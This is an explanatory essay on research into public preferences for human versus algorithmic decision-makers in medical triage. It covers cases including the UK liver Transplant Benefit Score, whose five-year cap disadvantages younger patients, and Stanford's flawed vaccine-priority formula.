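Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human decision-maker over an algorithm, even one that performs as well or better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described it in 2015. People in their research rejected an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when they could compare it with a person who did worse, according to the summary by Lünich and Kieslich (2022) in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*. MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports that people also forgive a human's errors more readily than a machine's. That would be a problem for triage, because ranking patients by predicted survival will sometimes mean refusing one who would have lived.

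In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found the same reluctance to let machines make moral decisions, for example about medical treatment, parole or military drones. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, trace it partly to a belief that machines have no mind, meaning that they can't plan and reason as people do or feel anything. Choosing who gets a ventilator is both a medical and a moral decision, so people are likely to be especially unwilling to leave it to a computer.

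In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Lay people in their study followed advice more closely when it came from an algorithm than when it came from another person. But Lünich and Kieslich point out that this preference disappeared when the human adviser was an expert, and in triage the alternative to an algorithm is usually an experienced doctor.

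*AI aversion or appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis, tries to reconcile these findings by combining 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. It proposes that people favour AI only if they think it more capable than a human and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. Where both conditions held, the average result favoured AI (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise it favoured humans (*d* = −0.50). The statistic *d* is the difference between two average ratings divided by their standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.50 means that a random person rating a human gives a higher score than a random person rating an AI about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference.

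MIT Sloan (2025) gives medical decisions as an example of a task in which people remain averse to AI even when it performs better. Triage may be a partial exception. A patient may want her own doctor to know her well and still not want anyone's personality to affect who gets the bed when she and a stranger both need it.

A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results from 76,142 people in two decades of experiments on consumers. The average aversion to AI was small (*d* = −0.21), and the article describes this resistance as changing rapidly and often an artefact of how researchers study it. The experiments closest to triage mostly date from 2020 to 2022, before tools such as ChatGPT were in daily use, so the overall level of aversion they recorded may be out of date. Differences between groups within one experiment should be less affected.

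### A hospital with a doctor or a hospital with an algorithm

Bigman and Gray later studied triage itself with Yam and other colleagues. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (2021) reports four experiments, run in 2020 with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore. Participants imagined that they had Covid-19 symptoms and that two nearby hospitals were running low on supplies. A doctor decided who got priority in one hospital, and an algorithm decided in the other. Some participants first read about inequality in the pandemic. In the first experiment, they learned that Black people made up 33% of Chicago's population and 72% of its Covid-19 deaths. Everyone then said which hospital they would go to.

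In the first three experiments, people answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm). In the fourth, they had to choose either the doctor or the algorithm.

| Participants | Number | Without the text on inequality | With the text on inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White Americans, May | 1,060 | 2.04 | 2.77 |
| Students in Singapore, June | 416 | 1.96 | 2.41 |
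| Black and White Americans, June | 483 | 2.03 | 2.39 |
| Americans of several ethnic groups, November | 860 | 18.8% chose the algorithm | 26.0% chose the algorithm |

Reading about inequality made the algorithm more attractive each time, with an average effect of *d* = 0.42 across the first three experiments (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.78). But even after reading about it, about three-quarters of the people who had to pick one still chose the doctor.

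The text had the most effect on people who had reason to fear discrimination. In the first experiment, it raised the average score among Black participants from 2.02 to 3.09, which is about neutral, but only from 2.06 to 2.40 among White participants. In the last experiment, the share who chose the algorithm rose from 21% to 33% among Black, Latino and Indigenous participants, and from 17% to 20% among White participants, an increase that could be chance. In Singapore, the text described migrant workers in crowded dormitories. None of the students belonged to that group, yet only those who placed themselves lower on the social ladder moved towards the algorithm.

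These results are less reliable than the sample size suggests. In the third and fourth experiments, the effect was statistically significant only after Bigman and colleagues excluded people who failed certain checks. One check asked whether the text had mentioned disparities. In the group that saw the extra text, this would have removed careless readers, while in the other group it would have removed people who remembered something they had never read, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. In the first and third experiments, participants also read that white doctors tend to under-diagnose Black patients, which strongly suggested what they should conclude. There was still an effect in the other two experiments, which left that sentence out.

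Bigman and colleagues suggest that reading about inequality weakens doctors' authority. In their third experiment, Black participants who had read the text agreed less with statements such as "I am completely comfortable submitting to the authority of doctors". But the researchers estimate that this accounted for only 0.06 of the 0.55-point shift in those participants' preference.

Participants were not told how the algorithm would rank patients. A Black participant who chose it to avoid a prejudiced doctor might have been ranked by SOFA score, which can overstate Black patients' risk. Bigman and colleagues accept that news of biased algorithms might turn people against using algorithms. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that people distrust doctors than that they trust any particular ranking rule.

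### Impartiality and the hope of an advantage

People may believe an algorithm is impartial and still not want it to judge them. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a manager chose who to hire and one where an AI did. On a scale from −10 (the manager is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial), the average answer was 4.18. Yet 76.7% wanted the manager to decide about them. One participant wrote that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm", and on average participants thought they had a better chance of getting the job if the manager decided.

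In a second experiment, Claudy and colleagues asked 369 people to choose between a human decider, who they were told was biased, and a program that ignored race, gender, age and class. The decisions concerned hiring, layoffs, university places and loans. The human was chosen by 63% of people when the bias would help them and by 19% when it would hurt them. When they didn't know which way the bias went, 63% chose the program.

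That last group, like Taurek's islanders, had to choose without knowing their own position, which gives people a reason to prefer an impartial rule. A patient already in hospital may know that she is articulate, or that her cousin works on the ward, and may therefore prefer that a doctor decide. If so, support for impersonal triage would be strongest before an emergency and would fall among people who expected to do well without it.

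Even when people expect prejudice, most can still prefer a human decider to an AI. In Claudy and colleagues' third experiment, 318 people imagined themselves as retail managers looking for a new job. Of those who imagined that their profession looked down on them, 41.4% wanted an AI to interview them, compared with 19.3% of those who imagined that it respected them. These participants could only suspect that the interviewer might be biased, whereas those in the second experiment knew that the decider was.

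None of these experiments concerned medicine, and losing a job differs from losing a ventilator. But participants could want the benefits of charm without thinking of it as a bribe or an injustice, and patients' families might feel the same.

### When the program performs better

Rolison and colleagues tested whether good performance could overcome the preference for humans. Their British participants considered waiting lists for non-emergency treatment, such as physiotherapy, that could be managed by either staff or an autonomous computer program. In a survey, 771 people rated how acceptable it was for each to make these decisions, giving staff an average of 3.95 out of 5 and a program 2.93. They thought that staff were better at reasoning flexibly, communicating and feeling, and that programs were better at avoiding bias and errors.

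In the next experiment, 300 people each rated 40 referral centres. Half were told that staff ran the centres, and half that programs did. An imaginary review panel had given each centre one to five stars for each of four qualities. Participants rated centres run by staff 0.31 points higher than centres run by programs with the same stars. The table shows how much one extra star added to a centre's rating, and how many extra stars a centre run by a program would need to be rated as highly as one run by staff.

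| Quality | Points per extra star | Extra stars needed |
|---|---|---|
| Making no errors | 0.40 | 1 |
| Making no biased decisions | 0.31 | 1 |
| Reasoning flexibly and communicating well | 0.22 | 2 |
| Feeling compassion | 0.14 | 3 |

A program with four stars for avoiding errors and three for everything else therefore came out slightly ahead of staff with three stars throughout. Even a five-star rating for compassion could not make up the difference, since it is only two stars above average.

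Another 153 people compared programs with staff directly, on a scale from −3 (staff much more appropriate) to +3 (the program much more appropriate). When the two performed equally, the average answer was −0.24. It rose to 0.33 when the program was better at avoiding errors and to 0.89 when it was much better. A final experiment with 310 people gave similar results, whether the decider had to follow fixed rules or could make its own. Participants apparently cared little about that difference, although it affects how easily a relative can check a decision.

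Rolison and colleagues describe earlier research by Chiara Longoni and others, in which people preferred a doctor's assessment of their health even when they read that a computer did as well or better. The two groups' findings may differ because Longoni's participants were thinking about their own care, while Rolison's were judging, much as an official would, who should run a waiting list.

Rolison's method also assumes that an outside panel can count mistakes. A panel could do this for many triage decisions, such as when a program adds up a SOFA score wrongly. But it could not call the choice between patients A and B a mistake until somebody had chosen the ranking rule. A hospital that advertised a program as almost free of errors might therefore win public support for a ranking rule that the program's accuracy does not justify.

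In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 people in the UK, of whom 69.2% found it acceptable to use AI to allocate donated livers. This is the only one of these studies to ask about AI allocating a scarce life-saving treatment without comparing it with a human. The researchers left out the comparison because they expected a general preference for humans to distort the answers. The result therefore shows that most participants could tolerate AI in this role, but not that they would choose it over a transplant committee.

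Acceptance was also conditional, as 87.2% wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the AI. An override could correct an obvious mistake, such as an error in scoring a lifelong disability, but it would also bring back the discretion that an impersonal system is supposed to remove. If the committee stepped in mainly for patients with persistent relatives or a good story, the final list could be as biased as one made without AI.

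Participants divided 100 points among five qualities a decider might have. Accuracy got the most, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. Participants were split on how to build the system, with 40.7% preferring AI that learns from past human decisions and 34.9% preferring AI with explicitly programmed objectives. If the AI learns from past decisions, nobody has to agree on how much each factor should count, but the system copies whatever weights past committees used. Many participants therefore accepted a method that makes disputed values harder to see. However, the question was difficult for people who had only just read a short explanation, and about a quarter had no preference.

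### The objection to becoming a number

An algorithm can be free of bias and still seem unfair. In research on hiring and layoffs published in 2020, David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon found that people judged decisions by an algorithm less fair than the same kind of decisions by a person. According to Claudy and colleagues, this was because people thought algorithms reduce a person to a few measurable qualities and lose the context. For example, a manager might know that an employee's sales fell in the year her husband was dying. An algorithm that used only sales figures would not take this into account, and she could feel that nobody had judged her even if it treated every employee identically.

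Similarly, Longoni's participants were more resistant to a computer's assessment if they thought of themselves as unlike other people, and less resistant when the decision concerned an average person. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the 163-study meta-analysis, attributes this resistance to a "psychological need to be recognized as a unique individual" in the National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No*.

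The liver survey shows how this can outweigh a belief in impartiality. Most participants thought that AI would be less biased (82.0%) and more consistent (89%) than humans, but most also thought that it would be worse at considering the nuances of each case (73.3%) and would dehumanise healthcare (61.6%). Of these four beliefs, the one about dehumanisation best predicted whether someone found the AI unacceptable. Expecting the AI to be consistent made no significant difference.

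There are two complaints about reducing patients to numbers. The first is that the numbers leave out something relevant to the decision, as when a coma score ignores a man's lifelong inability to speak. The second is that treating a patient as a set of measurements is disrespectful, however accurate the measurements are. Better data could fix the first problem but not the second, and might make the second worse if the hospital collected more intimate facts to predict survival.

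One reply is that a rule is impartial because it ignores most of a person's life. The Seattle committee looked at the whole person, and its critics objected to that. A woman who wants the hospital to know that she is raising two grandchildren is asking it to consider something a childless patient cannot offer. People may reasonably want doctors to listen to such facts and also want a ranking rule that gives those facts no weight.

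It is also unclear whether people object to computers or to scores. A New York triage officer who works only from clinical data also reduces patients to numbers. The usual experiment compares an algorithm with a human who uses personal judgment, so it cannot show how people would react to a human who applied a printed table. If people disliked the human with the table just as much as the algorithm, replacing the software with a triage officer would not increase acceptance. If they disliked the human much less, a hospital could gain acceptance by having a person announce the software's result, but it would then have a duty to tell patients that the software had made the decision.

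Some ways of reducing algorithm aversion seem to work to a degree. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues report Longoni's finding that explaining how an AI considers individual factors reduces aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on such methods, found a modest overall effect of 0.23. In triage, though, an explanation that makes people feel recognised could mislead them if the facts they care about don't affect their place in the queue.

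When people see a machine as unable to understand them, they are also less likely to suspect it of bias. Rolison and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to see bias in a decision that disadvantaged one race or gender if an algorithm had made it. Other researchers found that discrimination by an algorithm provoked less moral outrage than discrimination by a person, because people attribute prejudiced motives to humans. A score that repeatedly denied ventilators to Black patients might therefore attract less suspicion than a doctor who did the same, although the patients would be no better off. These findings are some of the most direct experimental support for the claim that an algorithm's apparent neutrality can conceal a disputed judgment.

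### When people dislike the result

Most of these experiments end before participants learn the outcome, but Lünich and Kieslich's included one. In spring 2021, when Covid-19 vaccine was still scarce in Germany, they told some of their 1,602 participants that teachers would have priority and the others that prisoners would. Some participants read that the country's expert commission on vaccination had drawn up the plan, and others that a computer system had. Everyone then rated the decision's legitimacy by saying how far they accepted it, agreed with it, were satisfied with it and recognised it.

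Participants had already rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how they would feel about early vaccination for various groups. The average was 4.31 for teachers and 2.09 for prisoners. Putting prisoners first lowered the decision's legitimacy rating by 0.66 points out of 5, from about 3.3 to 2.7. Whether the commission or the computer had decided seemed to matter very little. For the same priority group, the estimated ratings for the two deciders were within a few hundredths of a point of each other.

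Lünich and Kieslich had expected that people who trusted the decider would accept even a result they disliked. They found no sign of this for either the commission or the computer. They conclude that making an AI system trustworthy will not necessarily make the public see its decisions as legitimate.

The experiment does not prove that people react to an unwelcome decision in the same way whoever makes it. The published model comparing the two deciders assumes the same 0.66-point drop for both when prisoners are put first, and tests only whether the effect of trust differs between them. The size of the drop could differ too, but the model was not built to detect that. Participants were also judging a policy for whole groups, and most were neither teachers nor prisoners.

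Even so, the result fits with part of the liver survey, in which Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues told half the participants that a committee would make the decision and half that an AI would. The two halves gave almost the same answers about which facts should count, such as urgency and the chance of survival. People seem to apply the same views on who should come first whether a human or a machine decides. They might therefore object to an algorithm that ranked a popular group last, even if it was impartial.

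### An AI that shares a medic's priorities

In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has built AI to match the values of the person using it. DARPA's *SBIR*, an August 2025 call for related proposals, describes the problem as making decisions when trusted people disagree and no right answer exists. Battlefield triage is the main example.

The programme's researchers first measure attributes that affect how a person makes such decisions. McVay, de Visser and colleagues list four in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Two are how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened and how far someone favours patients from their own unit. The other two concern the medic's own safety and whether to search for more casualties or stay with the present ones.

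*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes how the company's system then makes a choice. A large language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option whose rating is closest to a target. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 out of 1 for favouring her own unit, and the model rates treating a lightly wounded comrade first at 0.9 and treating a badly wounded stranger first at 0.1. The first rating is closer to her score, so an AI aligned with her would treat the comrade first.

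McVay and colleagues tested whether such alignment produces trust. They recruited 75 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant answered a set of triage questions and then saw the decisions of several AIs, including one close to their own priorities, one far from them and a baseline AI not aligned with anyone. Participants trusted an AI more the closer its decisions were to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the AIs differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several, so agreement accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

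Participants also had to choose which AI they would rather leave decisions to. McVay and colleagues report that "delegators" chose the aligned AI over the baseline in 85% of these choices, which matches Kitware's stated target for the programme's second phase. They do not define "delegators" in the presentation. If the term means people who were willing to delegate at all, the figure leaves out the participants most sceptical of AI.

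A forced choice can also turn a mild preference into a large majority, so 85% and a correlation of 0.22 are compatible. If nearly everyone trusted the aligned AI slightly more, nearly everyone would choose it. Neither figure measures how many medics would prefer an AI to a colleague, because every comparison was between AIs.

The findings still bear on a common argument for impersonal triage, that people will trust a machine because it is impartial. Participants trusted an AI somewhat more when its choices matched their own on questions with no agreed answer. One of those questions was whether to favour one's own unit, and a medic who would do so agrees most with an AI that openly does the same. McVay and colleagues did not compare an AI that participants knew to be impartial with one they knew to be partial, so impartiality may also build trust. But agreement with the user's values seems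 to be a separate source of trust, and the two can conflict.

Alignment of this kind suits a medic who is handing over her own decisions, but it would suit a hospital much less. If each doctor had an AI that shared his or her priorities, decisions would again vary from doctor to doctor, which triage protocols exist to prevent. The hospital could instead align one AI with an agreed set of values, but then many doctors and most patients would be using a system aligned with someone else.

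### From a vignette to a refused ventilator

None of these experiments reproduces the position of a family that has just learned their mother will not get a ventilator. Bigman's participants chose a hospital before anything had happened to them, and the German participants learned about a policy for strangers. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who judge AI advice without acting on it, from people who must decide whether to follow it. The family belongs to neither group, because the decision concerns them closely but they have no say in it.

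Researchers have also mostly recorded what people say. Of the 440 results in *Not all AI is created equal*, only 67 measured behaviour. In the 163-study meta-analysis, AI did better when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, so people may accept an algorithm less readily than they say they would. Bigman and colleagues consider a realistic test unethical because it would mean asking people with acute Covid-19 to choose between a doctor and an algorithm as they arrived at the hospital. They suggest starting with less urgent illnesses.

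Some of the findings probably carry over. The family will care about the result, as the German participants did, and they have much stronger reasons to. Dietvorst's work suggests that a visible error would turn them against an algorithm faster than against a doctor. But they may never see an error, because nobody can show that a patient who died without a ventilator would have lived with one. They may treat the death as proof of a mistake, or never learn enough to suspect one.

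Other findings are harder to apply because the vignettes offer only a choice between "doctor" and "algorithm". In a real hospital, a triage officer might apply a score that software had calculated, and a doctor might then explain the decision to the family. Relatives could be angry about the doctor's manner, the officer's absence or how the score treated the patient's age, and these vignettes cannot separate those reasons. In most of the experiments, participants also do not know what the algorithm is designed to achieve. A real family could ask, and might care more about an answer such as "we save the patients most likely to survive" than about whether a person or a program had estimated the odds.

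Vignettes are a better guide to how the public would react when a health ministry first announces that software will help to rank patients, because people would then have only a short description to go on. The evidence here suggests that many people would expect the software to be fairer than doctors, that most would still want doctors to make the final decision, and that people who expected doctors to treat them badly would object least to the software.

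## Allocation scores in real use

Vignettes cannot show what happens when a formula ranks real patients. The pandemic provided little evidence of this because hospitals prepared ventilator scores but hardly ever used them to refuse anyone treatment. The fullest record of a score in use comes from liver transplantation in the UK.

### Ventilator protocols in the pandemic

Italy was among the first countries to face the kind of emergency that the protocols describe. On 6 March 2020 SIAARTI, the Italian society of anaesthetists and intensive care doctors, advised units with too few beds to favour patients with the best chance of survival and the most years left to live. It added that an age limit might become necessary. The advice included no score or specific age limit and was not binding on hospitals, so doctors in Lombardy chose case by case. Some of them described their choices to Lisa Rosenbaum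 for an article in the New England Journal of Medicine that month, but asked not to be named.

Because SIAARTI had published its criteria, others could object to them. In April 2020, Italy's National Bioethics Committee said that doctors should use clinical criteria and that selection by age, sex, disability or social role was unacceptable. In January 2021, too late for anyone refused a bed in March 2020, SIAARTI and the Italian society of legal medicine issued new guidance that counts age only as part of an overall assessment and sets no fixed cut-off.

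In the United States, New York did not activate its ventilator guidelines in the spring of 2020. Idaho activated crisis standards of care in September 2021, first in the north and then across the state. Alaska had extended its own crisis standards to 20 facilities by early October, and a hospital in Helena, Montana, also adopted crisis standards. These standards mostly allowed hospitals to put beds in classrooms, give each nurse more patients and postpone operations. There seems to be no well-documented case in these states of a hospital refusing or removing a ventilator because of a patient's SOFA score, but hospitals had little reason to publicise such cases, so some may have gone unreported.

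Doctors did choose between patients without using scores. The New York Times reported in October 2021 that the largest hospital in Alaska had one intensive care bed coming free and several patients who needed it. Steven Floerchinger and his colleagues discussed the cases and chose a patient in their emergency room, whom they thought they were more likely to save. Another patient, who needed to be flown in from a rural community for emergency surgery, had to wait and died. The doctors applied much the same principle as New York's guidelines, but through discussion instead of points. SOFA scores also don't measure the disadvantage of being a flight away from the hospital.

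Catherine Butler and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 60 American clinicians on the first months of the pandemic. Their hospitals had planned to rank patients formally, but the clinicians more often faced unforeseen shortages. In New York, for example, hospitals ran short of dialysis machines and of nurses to run them, and some shortened dialysis sessions so they could treat more patients.

Such dilution can kill patients even when no one ranks them. Sameer Kadri and colleagues (2021) estimated from the records of 558 American hospitals that nearly a quarter of Covid-19 deaths between March and August 2020 were potentially due to the strain of surging caseloads. The families of those patients had no decision to appeal. Where doctors rationed informally, outsiders could question the values behind a choice only if someone who was present described it.

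### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation in the UK, has used a formula to rank most adults waiting for a liver. Before that, it offered each liver to a regional transplant centre, whose doctors chose a patient mainly by need. NHS Blood and Transplant made the change to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

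When a liver becomes available, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible patient. It uses two statistical models, which NHS statisticians built from the records of earlier patients. The waiting-list model estimates how long the patient would live without a transplant. The transplant model estimates how long the same patient would live with this particular liver. The score is the difference:

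score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

The patient with the highest score is offered the liver first. If the patient's surgeon declines, the offer goes to the next patient on the list. A surgeon can therefore decline a liver but cannot move a patient up the list. Most people in the British survey by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues wanted a committee to have that power over an AI system.

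BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* (2023) reports 28 inputs to the liver allocation score, 21 about the patient and seven about the donor. The official policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), now lists 16 about the patient and six about the donor. The patient inputs include age, type of liver disease, blood tests of liver and kidney function, and the size and number of any liver tumours. The donor inputs include age, diabetes and cause of death.

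People still decide how much some of these inputs count. In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight for being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer, although the statisticians had found that this factor helped to predict survival.

The scheme also uses other principles of allocation. Patients in immediate danger come before everyone on the ordinary list, in order of registration. If a liver is suitable for splitting, children and very small adults usually get the first offer of one part. For the remaining adults, the software chooses at random between two lists. There is a 90% chance that it offers the liver to people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, ranked by score, and a 10% chance that it offers it to people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, ranked by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts had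 stopped still go to regional centres, where doctors choose the recipient.

The score therefore decides fewer cases than its reputation suggests. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which runs to September 2025, about 2,400 of roughly 6,600 transplants went to patients on the list ranked by score.

### Why young patients score low

The UK's formula for allocating livers favours older patients, although its aim of gaining years of life should favour the young. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Both of the formula's models stop counting after five years. If a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old needed the same liver, the formula would ignore any years either would live beyond the fifth, even if doctors knew exactly how long each would live.

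| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive without a transplant | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Years alive with a transplant | 35 | 12 |
| Full gain in years | 32.5 | 11.25 |
| Gain counted within five years | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 |

The older patient gets the liver because they gain more within five years, although the younger patient would gain almost three times as much over a lifetime. Only those five years count, and the 2.5 years the younger patient could survive without a transplant are subtracted from them, so being able to wait longer lowers the younger patient's score.

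Researchers measured the effect with data on 1,808 people whom Edinburgh's transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. They combined each patient's age and blood results with representative synthetic data, then calculated the scores. The table shows medians. Severity is measured on a British scale based on blood tests. Patients normally need a score of at least 49 to join the waiting list.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
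|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by this scale, but the older one scored nearly twice as high. Almost all of the gap comes from the waiting-list model, in which the groups differ by 598 days, compared with 26 days in the transplant model. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while their disease was still too mild for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients had to reach a severity above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which the researchers used for comparison, did not give priority by age.

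None of this proves the predictions are wrong. If older patients do die sooner without a transplant, the formula is identifying people in more immediate danger. The Edinburgh researchers suspect the predictions are somewhat inaccurate, because follow-up was short and waiting-list records can be biased. But the larger problem would remain even if the predictions were perfect, as it does in the invented example.

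Narayanan and colleagues point out that the cap also defeats one of NHS Blood and Transplant's purposes for the scheme, which was to gain the most years of life. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so under the cap nearly everyone's expected survival with a new liver is around 4.5 years. The transplant model therefore barely affects the ranking. The score mostly measures how soon someone will die without a transplant, which makes the scheme closer to treating the sickest first.

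The developers chose a five-year limit because their data went no further. Nobody seems to have decided that a young person's later decades were worth nothing. The limit looked like a technical choice, and official descriptions of the scheme emphasized the 28 inputs instead. A reader could study every input and find nothing wrong, because the important value judgment was in what the models predicted.

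### Who noticed, and when

In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group said in its official feedback that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. The group added that waiting also did particular damage to these patients' careers and family lives, but the cap was kept.

The first correction was to the waiting-list model, which predicted that patients with liver cancer would live longer than otherwise identical patients without it. As a result, the scheme rarely gave cancer patients livers by score during its first three years. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, so the error was not visible in either set of weights and appeared only when someone ran the same invented patients through both models. Monitoring by NHS Blood and Transplant led to a revision, and new weights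 took effect in October 2022. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in The Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) then argued that doctors and patients need to be able to understand how such a formula reaches its result.

The scheme's monitoring committee was slower to act on age. In 2022, PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood), heard complaints of very long waits. The committee had raised no concern about these patients. A committee that watches mainly for deaths can easily miss people who survive on the list but suffer for years.

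Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, made the issue public. According to a Financial Times investigation that Narayanan and colleagues summarise, she learned of the score by accident, and her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She then found a web calculator built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, which showed her how strongly the formula favoured older patients. The models are ordinary regressions, but she did not need to understand them to see what they did with her own details.

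BBC News reported that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and that the gap had grown to 156 days. The "four times" in its headline seems to describe the growth of that gap, since younger patients had not waited nearly four times as long as older ones. The transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton told the BBC that most of his younger patients were born with liver disease or developed it early, and had not caused it by drinking. The British survey on ventilators suggests that many people would want the score to take this into account, but it does not.

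### Has the score saved lives?

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) defend the scheme in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They used a simulation to compare several ways of ranking patients and found that the benefit score performed best. In the first two years of real use, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, people lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Death rates on the list also became equal across age groups. A defender can therefore say that the scheme shifted livers towards people who had been more likely to die waiting.

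Allen and some of the other researchers work for NHS Blood and Transplant, which is a reason to read the results carefully but not to dismiss them. A more serious problem is that livers began to be shared nationally at the same time as the score was introduced. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing, or a better measure of need, explains much of the improvement. Comparing the years before and after the change cannot separate these causes.

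The early gains are also less clear in later data. In the ninety-month review, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on when they joined. Before the scheme, the figure was 10% or 11%. The later period includes Covid-19, when several centres closed temporarily, so the formula may not have caused the worst result. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

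### The review of the liver scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review in 2025, and the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. Seven patient groups replied jointly in April in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), asking for an independent review of the calculation, more weight for years of life beyond the first five, and a measure of quality of life on the waiting list. One patient, who received a liver at 27, wrote of having secretly planned suicide if life on the list got any worse.

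Disability groups object when a poor quality of life after treatment lowers a patient's priority. The liver patients want people whose lives are miserable *before* treatment to get higher priority, as a sign of need. Quality of life before treatment would be hard to measure fairly, as the groups acknowledge, and doctors could exaggerate how bad it is to get livers for their own patients.

PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the draft review in September 2025, describes the main recommendations. The reviewers proposed a simpler score based on need, with no separate, unadjusted weight for age. They also proposed a calculator for patients and an immediate appeals process. At the time, the policy allowed for exceptional cases, but patients had no ordinary way to challenge their priority. The charity was angry that some changes to the scheme had been delayed for more than five years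 after officials agreed to them.

Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the reviewers had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the changes. Rowe had co-written the critical letter in The Lancet two years earlier. In a paper from late 2025, statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant say they are helping to evaluate the changes, to make sure that "no patients are disadvantaged".

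That is probably impossible while livers are scarce. A score based only on severity would rank the typical younger and older patients in the Edinburgh data equally, and some livers would again go to younger patients. If the waiting-list model correctly predicts who will die soonest, more older patients would die waiting. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any change in favour of one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". He is right, but that doesn't justify keeping the present balance, which resulted largely from how many years of data the developers had.

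People can get an unfair rule changed faster when it is easier to understand. Until December 2026, children in the UK ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Families and doctors protested that children were waiting five times longer than adults. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December that it would give children much higher priority from the following week. Anyone could understand the old rule from one sentence, but the liver formula's effect on young adults was clear only after someone had worked out the scores.

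### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals in California used a points formula to choose the first 5,000 staff for Covid-19 vaccination, and a protest soon followed. ProPublica reported that the list included only seven of more than 1,300 residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training. Many residents were treating Covid-19 patients every day, but some colleagues who saw patients by video from home came before them.

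MIT Technology Review obtained an outline of the formula. Staff earned points for age, with extra points for those under 25 or over 65, and for how common infection was in their job and department. State guidelines supplied further points. Most residents are in their late twenties or thirties, so they missed the extra points for age. They also rotate between departments, and a chief resident told colleagues by email that residents had no fixed location to enter. The formula gave no one points for direct contact with infected patients.

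Some of this was defensible. Older people are far more likely to die of Covid-19, so a hospital might reasonably vaccinate a 66-year-old before a 30-year-old resident. Others would put exposure first, because those who care for infected patients are more likely to catch the virus and pass it on. The formula's designers had taken a side in that dispute, but the missing locations then pushed residents further down the list for no reason.

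The residents noticed the problem as soon as they saw who was on the list, without needing to see the formula, because they knew what their colleagues did all day. On 18 December they protested, and a manager told them that the algorithm, which ethicists and infectious disease experts had spent weeks on, "clearly didn't work right". But people had written every rule in it, and the software had only added up the points. The residents said hospital leaders had known of the problem for several days and had gone ahead anyway.

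This is close to what Rubel, Castro and Pham call agency laundering, but Stanford's leaders apologised the same day, took responsibility and promised to vaccinate frontline residents promptly. The residents had advantages over liver patients, who are scattered and ill. The residents were healthy, worked in one place, could embarrass their employer in front of television cameras, and were asking for doses that the hospital would soon have anyway. In the liver case, ten years passed between the 2015 warning and the review.

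### Emergency department queues

AI already helps sort patients in some emergency departments. A nurse normally gives each new arrival a priority level after a short conversation and a few measurements. A model can use the same information to estimate who will need critical care and suggest a level to the nurse.

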